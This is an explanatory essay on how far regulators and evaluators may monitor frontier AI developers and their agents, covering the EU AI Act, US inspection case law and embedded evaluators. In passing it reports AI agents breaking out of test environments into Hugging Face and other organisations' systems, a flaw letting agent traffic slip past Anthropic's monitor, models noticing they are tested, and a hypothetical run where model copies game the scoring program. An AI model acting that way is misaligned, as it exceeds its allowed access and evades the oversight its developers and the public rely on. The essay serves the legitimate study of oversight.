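# Limits on Monitoring AI Developers, Evaluators and Deployed AI Systems

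## Who monitors whom in AI development

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Outsiders monitor these developers, and the developers also do a lot of monitoring themselves. Regulators send them questions. Independent researchers test their models and, since 2026, sometimes do so from the developer's own office. The developers read the logs of their AI systems, look for abuse among their customers and investigate employees suspected of leaking. Monitoring ranges from a single letter from a regulator to permanent access to a company's computers.

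Much of the monitoring in AI development covers lawful activity, meaning conduct that breaks no law, binding commitment or company rule, whether or not it is risky. People disagree about whether it should. Allowing monitoring only after a suspected violation protects people and companies that have done nothing wrong, but it also means that nobody outside looks at a dangerous but permitted project until it has already caused trouble.

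### The relations of monitoring

The European Union provides a recent example of public authorities monitoring developers. Its AI Act puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Office's enforcement powers over these companies began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Its account does not link those questions to a suspected breach. The Office sent other requests specifically to more than 30 companies that had neither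 published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks.

Outside evaluators have no such legal power and need the developer's agreement to get access. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic in this role, attacking the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found, in which changing a single setting made agent traffic look like something else, so the monitoring skipped it. METR thought the flaw would be nearly impossible to spot without inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

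Developers also watch their staff. OpenAI said it found a recording device hidden in one of its offices, used its own AI models to trace the device, and then identified an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. The company dismissed the employee and went to the FBI, which made an arrest, according to Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*.

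With AI agents and customers, the order is often reversed, and the developer searches a large body of records to find out whether anything is wrong. After OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own model tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Among customers, OpenAI said that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning for use in building rival systems. Zee News reported 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, with related activity in a cluster of over 15,000 users. A company can presumably detect a pattern spread so thinly across accounts only by comparing the traffic of a great many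 people, most of them innocent.

Developers also monitor the evaluators they let in. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo, which tests models for scheming against their developers, would work within OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Charnock and colleagues list further controls that a developer might apply, including company laptops, activity logs, supervision and screening of whatever leaves the building. Their reason is that an evaluator working in the office will overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to the assessment, and this information may be very valuable to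 a competitor. But a developer could also learn from the activity logs which line of inquiry the evaluator is following.

### Three rules for starting a check

A hypothetical case helps show why the starting rule matters. A developer is three weeks into an eight-week training run, in which a model learns from a very large number of scored attempts at tasks. The company lets copies of the model write notes in a shared folder. The copies begin to fill the folder with guesses about how the scoring program works, and they read one another's guesses. Scores rise faster than anyone forecast. No law forbids any of this, and the company's public commitments, contracts and staff rules do not mention it.

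The scenario is plausible. Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement on o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The share of cases in which o3's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% early in one stage of training to over 20% later.

Under a suspicion trigger, monitoring may begin only when there is specific evidence that a particular party has broken a rule. Nobody outside the developer checks the hypothetical run, even if an engineer has sent colleagues a worried message, because worry is not evidence of a breach. If the copies break into another company's server in week six, the check begins only after the harm has happened. If they never do, the developer has kept its research private and no inspector has wasted a month on the run. Nobody can tell from the rule itself how often odd runs end each way.

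A routine inspection happens on a schedule or at random, without evidence against the party. Whether it finds the notes depends heavily on the date. Suppose the notes stay in the folder for four weeks before the company clears it. An inspector who arrives on one random day in a thirteen-week quarter has a 4 in 13 chance, about 31%, of arriving before the notes are gone, and must still think of opening the folder. An inspector who arrives later can find them only if the company kept a copy. Charnock and colleagues add that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to tidy up, which is the usual argument for unannounced visits. An inspection tied to the model's release would come later still. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the worst incidents of 2026, because those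 arose much earlier in development.

Continuous monitoring means standing access to a party's systems, records or staff that does not start or end with any single event. An evaluator with that access can read notes while a project is under way and ask the engineers about them the same day. The evaluator also sees failed experiments, design secrets and staff conversations, even at a company that has broken no rule. Access does not guarantee understanding, even for insiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's own engineers noticed some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

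Some proposals fall between these rules. Charnock and colleagues discuss "event-based" assessments, which start when something on an agreed list happens: a large jump in capability, new tools for the agents, a change to the monitoring, a serious incident, or a failed safeguard. Most of these events involve no violation, so the list covers far more than a trigger based on suspicion would. In the invented case, the surprising scores might be enough to start an assessment. But only the developer can see most of these events, so the evaluator has to rely on it to report them. For similar reasons, Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with periodic reviews as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators.

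### What a limit can restrict

A limit on monitoring can restrict what starts it, what it covers, who sees the result and what anyone may do with the result. In practice, the rules can be generous on one of these and strict on another.

Most of the limits on embedded evaluators concern what information they can see. METR's staff have standing access at Anthropic, so their access doesn't depend on a trigger. But Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the outside assessors at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack messages.

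Once an evaluator has found something, restrictions can apply to who sees it. The public might get a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that a review took place, or nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic has kept the right to redact defined kinds of information from METR's work before publication. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, so readers can at least learn roughly where the gaps are.

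Restrictions on use matter because an evaluator who has learned how one developer trains its models could take a job with a rival. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest cooling-off periods, citing a US law that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. However, a contract between a developer and its evaluator would not bind a court that ordered disclosure. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

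These restrictions draw on two ideas from data protection. Minimisation means collecting, showing and keeping no more information than the purpose requires. Purpose limitation means that information gathered for one purpose may not be used for another. Suppose an evaluator reads the engineers' chat channel to understand the notes in the shared folder and comes across a message about someone's medical leave. Under minimisation, a filter should have removed the message before the evaluator opened the channel, or the evaluator should at least keep no copy. Under purpose limitation, an evaluator who has seen the message may not pass it to the personnel department.

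Filtering what evaluators can see carries different risks from restricting how they use it. Charnock and colleagues observe that access to internal messaging is hard to scope because it mixes safety matters with personal information and business strategy. A strict filter may remove the one offhand remark that explains an unusual training run. A rule about use keeps the remark available, but it works only if the evaluator follows it. Charnock and colleagues lean towards trusting evaluators, who they say should get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. A strict data-minimisation approach would instead require evaluators to show why they need the information.

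Both ideas also require someone to have stated a purpose. The EU's requests to model providers meet this requirement, since each must give its legal basis and purpose and identify the information it seeks. These statements help a developer judge whether a request is excessive, but they do not by themselves forbid the Office from using the answers elsewhere.

### What counts as a violation

"Monitor only on suspicion of a violation" covers at least four standards, because the suspected violation may be of a law, a published safety framework, a contract or a staff policy.

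In its most familiar sense, a suspicion trigger for a regulator is evidence that some legal duty has gone unmet. How much evidence is needed depends on the statute, and what counts as a breach is not always clear. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its model testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the claims as public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim is specific to AI, so a company could comply with every AI statute and still face both. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

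A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will test for and handle severe risks. Companies tend to word these loosely. Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". A developer that skips an outside evaluation has therefore not clearly broken its word, so a rule that triggers monitoring when a breach is suspected would rarely take effect. Most of the evidence of a breach would also be inside the company. Legislators have begun to attach duties to these documents. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, whether or not anyone suspects a violation.

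A breach of contract is a matter between the parties who signed it. If an Apollo assessor had a long private conversation with an OpenAI employee who was not on the approved list, and told nobody, the assessor would break the terms of access but commit no offence. OpenAI, which controls the access, would be the one to suspect the breach.

Monitors have the most discretion when an employer enforces its own staff policy, because the employer can write the rule, form the suspicion, run the investigation and decide the outcome. OpenAI, for example, parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures, violating our policies". The company did not specify what the information was, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

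Requiring everyone to have grounds for suspicion before monitoring, in the name of fairness, would restrict oversight of companies much more than it would restrict companies' monitoring of people. Where few specific rules govern how a developer trains its models, a regulator or evaluator who had to wait for evidence of a breach could seldom begin. An employer with a broad confidentiality policy, however, can find grounds for suspicion on most days.

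### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluation mostly meant testing a model through an external connection shortly before its release, and few people outside the industry cared who had access to what information. Then AI agents began to escape their test environments. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's disclosures followed, and in August there were reports of a similar episode at Meta. The companies' internal safeguards had failed, and no outsider had been in a position to notice beforehand.

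In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November but said they did not meet the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. The large laboratories had also signed a White House accord on external auditors in late September, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the oversight remained voluntary and that the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders see.

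Before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company faced two complaints within a few months of each other, that it monitored its agents too little and that it monitored its employees too closely. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. If he is right, the search for the source of a leak has also made it harder for evaluators to learn anything from the staff they interview.

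## When inspectors may enter a business without suspicion

In the United States, a regulator usually needs no evidence of wrongdoing to inspect a company. It often needs a warrant, which is a judge's written permission to search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government and allows warrants only on "probable cause". In police work, probable cause means good reason to think that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. For inspections, the Supreme Court has given the phrase a much weaker meaning, and a judge may issue a warrant on the basis of an inspection schedule.

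The Court developed these rules in disputes about salt, housing, quarries and junkyards, but they would also apply to an inspector whom Congress or a state sent into an AI developer's premises. They do not restrict METR or Apollo Research, which are private organisations that enter by agreement.

### Demands for records

The least intrusive way to inspect a company is to make it hand over information. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a demand in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, had ordered Morton Salt and other producers to stop certain trade practices, and a court of appeals had told them to report on their compliance within 90 days. When the FTC later demanded further reports, the companies refused.

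The Court sided with the FTC. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or just to make sure there is none. Its demand for information must be within its legal authority, not too vague, and reasonably relevant to the inquiry. He added that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, because the public gives them the privilege of acting as artificial persons.

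By that standard, a regulator with the right statute could ask a developer for every note its AI agents had written to a shared folder in the past three months. The regulator would not have to suspect the developer of anything, but it would have to know that such folders exist. The developer would do the searching, so the regulator would see only what the developer found and chose to send.

It is less clear how long such demands can continue. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls this unusual, because earlier surveys under the same legal power had recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time.

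### Warrants based on a schedule

Inspectors face stricter rules when they want to enter a building. The Supreme Court case *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) began with a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building in November 1963. The manager told the inspector that Camara, the ground-floor tenant, was living in the back of his unit, which the city said the building's permit did not allow. Camara turned inspectors away three times in 16 days because they had no warrant. The city then prosecuted him for refusing.

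In Camara's case, the Court overruled a five-to-four decision from eight years earlier that had allowed health inspections of homes without a warrant. Justice Byron White called it "anomalous" to protect people fully only when the government suspects them of a crime. Without a warrant, a tenant could not tell whether the inspector had proper authority or how far the search could go. The tenant could challenge the inspector only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

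Camara had also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only with reason to believe that his own home broke the housing code, but the Court rejected this. Police looking for stolen goods cannot reasonably search a whole city, so they need grounds for picking one house. But a housing programme tries to keep every building safe, including from unintentional hazards. White's example was faulty wiring, which an inspector cannot see from the street and an occupant may not recognise. A judge could therefore approve an inspection based on the time since the last one, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

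The point about wiring fits AI development better than any other reasoning in these cases. In the hypothetical training run, outsiders cannot see the notes that the agents leave one another, and the engineers may not understand them. But the Court also relied on the public's long acceptance of housing inspections and on their limited intrusion into private life. AI inspections have no such history, and reading an engineer's messages intrudes more than checking a fuse box.

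On the same day, *See v. City of Seattle* (White, 1967) extended the warrant requirement to commercial premises. The owner of a locked warehouse had refused to admit a fire inspector on a routine citywide round. The opinion notes that Seattle's fire chief could enter a building with one or two homes only with reasonable cause to believe that it violated the fire code. The city had set no such condition for warehouses, and the Court did not add one.

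Eleven years later, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what an acceptable inspection schedule might look like. A federal workplace-safety inspector had asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. The inspector said no, and that it had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, which the inspector did not have.

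Barlow won. White, again writing for the majority, objected that the statute gave inspectors in the field almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when. A warrant would show that a neutral official had checked the visit against a general plan, which might be based on how workers in various industries were spread across an area and how often the agency wanted to inspect in each part of it. The agency did not have to show that Barlow had probably broken a safety rule. But in its application to the lower court, it had said only that the visit belonged to "an inspection program", without describing the program or explaining why Barlow's business fell within it.

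The government also argued that employers would correct or hide violations while an inspector got a warrant. White replied that an inspector could get one *ex parte*, without telling the company, and return unannounced. He also expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant.

In *Barlow's*, the Court also said that employees remained free to report violations they saw at work and that the government could use those reports, but that this did not entitle an inspector to enter the areas where they worked. In a footnote, it added that a search involving documents needs a carefully defined scope. This point would be central to any AI inspection, because almost everything of interest at an AI developer is a document or a computer record.

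Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had invented a weaker kind of warrant. The Constitution forbids warrants without probable cause, and a routine inspection by definition starts without suspicion of the place inspected. He would have treated the safety inspections as reasonable without a warrant. He has a point about the Constitution's wording. Still, a warrant based on a plan gives a business some protection, because a regulator that wants to harass one company must explain to a judge how it chose that company.

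### Closely regulated industries

The Court had already made an exception for dealers in liquor and firearms. In *Barlow's* it explained that anyone who enters such a trade knows its long tradition of government supervision and in effect accepts it. Inspectors may visit these businesses without a warrant if the statute provides suitable limits.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to mines and quarries. Waukesha, a stone company in Wisconsin, had stopped an inspection because the inspector had no warrant. The Secretary of Labor sued to make the company admit inspectors, and a trial court ruled that the Constitution prohibited the searches. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that mining was among the most hazardous industries and that the inspections were regular, since the statute required at least four a year for underground mines and two for surface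 mines. It also thought that applying for a warrant each time might alert mine operators to the inspection.

The D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, still cited *Dewey* as authority for frequent mine inspections without a warrant or advance notice. But another appeals court treated a demand to read and copy a mine's records as a subpoena, a formal order to produce them, rather than as an unannounced physical search. Courts could draw the same distinction if an AI agency asked for a developer's logs without asking to enter the building.

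The full test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. They asked for his licence and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts, checked them on a police computer, and arrested him after finding that some of the items were stolen. It is unclear from the court record why they chose his yard that day.

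New York's highest court threw out the search, reasoning that the state had dressed up a hunt for stolen property as regulation. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Under its test, a government may inspect a business without a warrant if all of these conditions hold:

- The business belongs to a closely regulated industry, so that its owner has a reduced expectation of privacy.
- The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
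- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners to expect periodic inspections for specific purposes, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The majority found that New York met every condition. Thieves had taken more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, causing losses of more than $225 million. Stolen parts move through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors needed to arrive unannounced. The statute let them visit only vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, only during business hours, and examine only the required records and the vehicles those records covered. The Court also accepted that the statute set no limit on the number of visits.

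A dismantler had to register, pay a fee, display a number, keep a book and allow inspections. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that if this amounted to close regulation, few businesses in New York City would escape it. He also called it "bootstrapping" to count the inspections as evidence that the industry was closely regulated. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's courts rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution. A state that sends inspectors into AI companies may therefore have to satisfy a stricter rule than the federal one.

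*Burger* also gives inspectors broad freedom to use what they find. The majority saw no problem with police officers carrying out the inspection or finding evidence of crimes unrelated to the record-keeping rules. The officers also found a wheelchair and a walker from a stolen vehicle, but the Court did not decide whether the inspection covered them.

### Review before punishment

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), Justice Sotomayor wrote for a five-to-four majority that the inspection rule was unconstitutional. A business must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing. Without that chance, police could demand a hotel's register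 ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next demand.

The decision did not make suspicion a requirement again. Sotomayor explained that the officer could issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause to think the hotel had broken a rule. If the operator objected, someone such as an administrative law judge could rule on the objection. An officer who reasonably suspected that the operator would alter the register could guard it until the ruling.

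The city had also argued that hotels were closely regulated. Sotomayor answered that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. She wrote that hotels, unlike those industries, pose no inherent "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Licences, taxes and hygiene rules were too ordinary to make hotels closely regulated. Even if hotels had been in that category, the ordinance would have failed, because it gave the police no guidance on which hotels to search or how often. Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision apparently narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries.

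### A hypothetical statute for AI developers

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring every company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to register, keep its training logs for a year and report serious incidents. Inspectors from one named agency may arrive unannounced during business hours, four to six times a year. They may examine training logs, safety test results and records of what the company's AI agents did, but not personnel files or employees' phones. If a company refuses entry, the agency must seek a court order.

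The government would have the most trouble showing that AI development is closely regulated. It probably is not at present, because the existing duties to publish documents and hire auditors are recent and fairly limited. LawAI concludes that a robust federal system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The argument that owners accept supervision when they enter a trade is also weak for companies that started before the supervision existed.

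A new statute could change this, and the industry's youth would not rule it out. The Court in *Burger* repeated a remark from *Dewey* that it would be absurd to exempt new industries, such as nuclear power, merely because their regulation was recent. The pervasiveness and regularity of the regulation mattered more. Junkyards qualified with little more than registration and record-keeping. However, the Court also relied on 140 years of rules for junk shops in New York, and AI developers have no obvious predecessor. After *Patel*, a statute that required only registration, logs and incident reports might fall short. Licences, technical standards for training and the power to withdraw permission would make a much stronger case.

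The government could easily show a substantial interest. In *Burger*, the Court accepted preventing car theft as one, and the government could now point to AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

It is less clear whether the agency needs to enter without a warrant. It would argue that staff can delete a log in seconds. But Sotomayor rejected a similar argument about hotel registers, partly because an officer could get a warrant without notifying the hotel or could guard the register. A computer system is harder to guard, and by the time the agency had grounds to suspect tampering, the files might be gone. In the hypothetical run, the company clears the agents' notes after four weeks. If an objection took five weeks to resolve, the notes would be deleted before the agency won. Congress could fix much of this by requiring companies to preserve agents' notes along with the logs, which would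 weaken the agency's case for entering without a warrant.

The statute is a fairly good substitute for a warrant because it names the agency, the hours, the records and the number of visits. A law that let any official demand any record at any hour would almost certainly fail. The statute's weakest phrase is "records of what the company's AI agents did," which could cover nearly everything at a company that uses agents for most of its programming. A court would probably want narrower wording, such as records of agents that tried to reach outside networks.

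None of these decisions involved an inspector who stayed permanently. The Court accepted frequent visits, but a law providing for continuous monitoring would largely remove the limit on time. Congress would have to compensate by strictly limiting what the resident inspector could open.

If AI development does not count as closely regulated, the agency can still inspect without suspicion by getting a warrant. Suppose ten companies pass the computing threshold and the agency has staff for twenty visits a year. It could give each company two visits and draw the weeks by lot. A judge could approve each warrant after checking the list of companies and the draw, without any allegation against the company. The agency could also demand records by subpoena, as long as the company could object before facing a penalty.

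If AI development were treated as a closely regulated industry, inspectors could search a company without a judge's approval. Otherwise, a judge would first check whether the agency had singled the company out and how far the search could go. In either case, the Fourth Amendment would not require inspectors to suspect the company of wrongdoing.

### Suspicion in European competition law

The European Commission can search a company's offices for evidence of a cartel only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. The decision ordering the inspection must also state its subject and purpose.

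The EU's Court of Justice enforced those limits in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (C-583/13 P, 2015). In March 2011 the Commission inspected the German railway group over its prices for the electricity that powers trains. The Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint against DUSS, a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The inspectors found documents about DUSS, and the Commission ordered two more inspections on that subject. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those two inspections. Inspectors who come across a document about another matter by chance may use it as a reason to open a new inquiry, but they may not search for such documents deliberately.

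A rule like this would matter at an AI developer, where one folder may hold safety tests, business plans and gossip. *Burger* lets inspectors use evidence of other crimes that they find during a proper inspection. Under the *Deutsche Bahn* approach, what the inspectors had heard before they arrived would also matter. If an agency briefed inspectors on a rumour about a developer's training data and then sent them to check its security, it could lose the use of any evidence they found about the data.

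Companies in Europe also have some protection under human rights law. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, held that the right to respect for one's "home" can cover a company's business premises. French officials investigating public-works contractors had raided 56 companies in 1985 and taken thousands of documents without a judge's authorisation. The Court found the officials' powers too wide and the safeguards too weak, but accepted that a state might have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with a private house. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the EU's court decided that the Commission did not need a warrant, because judges could fully review its decision afterwards.

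Outside competition law, European regulators can sometimes inspect without suspicion. EU food law, for example, has authorities inspect businesses regularly and according to risk, normally without warning. Cartel inspectors, by contrast, are looking for an agreement that its members have hidden, so their work is closer to the police search in *Camara* than to the housing inspection. The AI Office's questions to developers about security and outside evaluation seem closer to the supervision of food businesses.

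A suspicion requirement can also defeat an inspection for reasons that have little to do with whether the company broke the law. In February 2017 the Commission searched the offices of Casino and Intermarché, two French supermarket groups, because it suspected, largely from interviews with suppliers, that they were coordinating their conduct. On 9 March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions because the Commission had not properly recorded those interviews, and without them it lacked sufficient grounds. Much of the early evidence about an AI developer would probably also be spoken, in phone calls from worried employees. A regulator bound by this rule would have to make a formal record of each call before relying on it, which would deter some employees from talking.

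## What AI laws let regulators demand from developers

The main laws on frontier AI let regulators ask developers for information without suspecting wrongdoing. The laws differ more in what regulators can do if the answer worries them. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can test the model themselves and order it off the market. American state laws rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. At the federal level, the FTC has consumer-protection powers that long predate the AI industry, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with the largest companies.

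### Information requests in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

An inquiry usually starts with a written request. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask for the documents a provider must keep, plus any other information "necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. That requirement limits what the Commission can request, but it can send a request to any provider without a complaint, an incident or any sign of a breach. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

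Article 91 contains no procedure for objecting to a request. A provider that finds a question excessive can try to persuade the AI Office to narrow it, or refuse to answer and defend itself if the Commission proposes a fine.

It is not entirely clear whether companies had to answer the first requests, in August 2026. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that a Commission spokesman also called them simple requests. Mondaq explains that, for the AI systems the Office supervises directly, companies may ignore a simple request but risk a fine for a misleading reply. But Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq treats the requests as binding, which seems the better reading,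 though a company that didn't reply could point to the title.

The Office did not choose the recipients at random. The companies that had published no summary of their training data had visibly missed a legal duty, so the Commission had grounds to suspect them, although the law did not require such grounds. Mätzler writes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

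A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also complain to the Office that the provider has broken its duties, according to the European Commission's page about complaints. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model under Article 90 of the EU AI Act.

The expert panel can issue an alert only if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, according to the article's text on ai-act-law.eu. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel need not suspect the developer of breaking any rule, so it can issue an alert about a model whose developer complies with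 the whole Act.

After an alert, the AI Office informs the board of national representatives and may use its investigative powers. The office can request information without an alert, so an alert mainly gives it expert reasons to examine one model before others.

### Evaluations by the AI Office

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office may assess a provider's compliance when the information it collected under Article 91 is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The words "in particular" mean that it can also investigate without an alert. Neither ground requires a suspected violation. The Office must consult the board before evaluating a model, and its request for access must state its purpose and reasons.

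The Act mentions access through a programming interface, the connection that customers' software uses, and access to source code. The Commission filled in the details in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may also ask for:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it
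- every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and possibly more

The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but the list is still much wider than what outside evaluators have obtained by agreement. For example, Anthropic can withhold its model architectures from METR, but the regulation has no equivalent exception.

The Commission may also require the provider to turn off any logging of the officials' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. This keeps the officials' line of inquiry private, but the provider's security team may then fail to notice if someone hijacks an official's account. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, had asked in April for significant improvements to the draft, including on model security and companies' rights of defence.

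The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they have shared owners, managers or staff with a provider, and what contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, whose staff work inside OpenAI under an agreement, might therefore have trouble qualifying. The developer can object that an expert does not meet the criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment.

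Neither Article 92 nor the regulation gives officials a general right to enter a developer's offices or question its staff. The evaluation concerns the model and has no maximum length, so a long evaluation with employee-level access could come close to continuous monitoring of one model, provided the Commission kept to its stated purpose.

### Corrective measures and fines

The Commission needs stronger grounds for some of its orders than for its questions. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, but it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. RGPD's *Article 93*, which gives a fuller text, shows that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this last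 measure is the most drastic, the article sets no separate evidence requirement for it, only the general condition that it be necessary and appropriate.

The July regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases. If a model risks serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. It therefore needs grounds for suspicion to stop a model, but this requirement does not apply to inspecting one.

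A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds information, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. The unredacted documents generally go to a small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, so the provider's own engineers may never read a rival's evidence against their company. Under *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

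The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct it penalizes. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court, according to the regulation's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, shortly before the first requests went out.

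### Models that are still in testing

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the summer's break-ins by the companies' agents and were sent after the companies' voluntary disclosures were judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The August safety requests covered almost exactly the same topics, so these may be the same letters. If so, the Commission chose at least some of the recipients because something had gone wrong, although Article 91 would have let it write to them even if nothing had.

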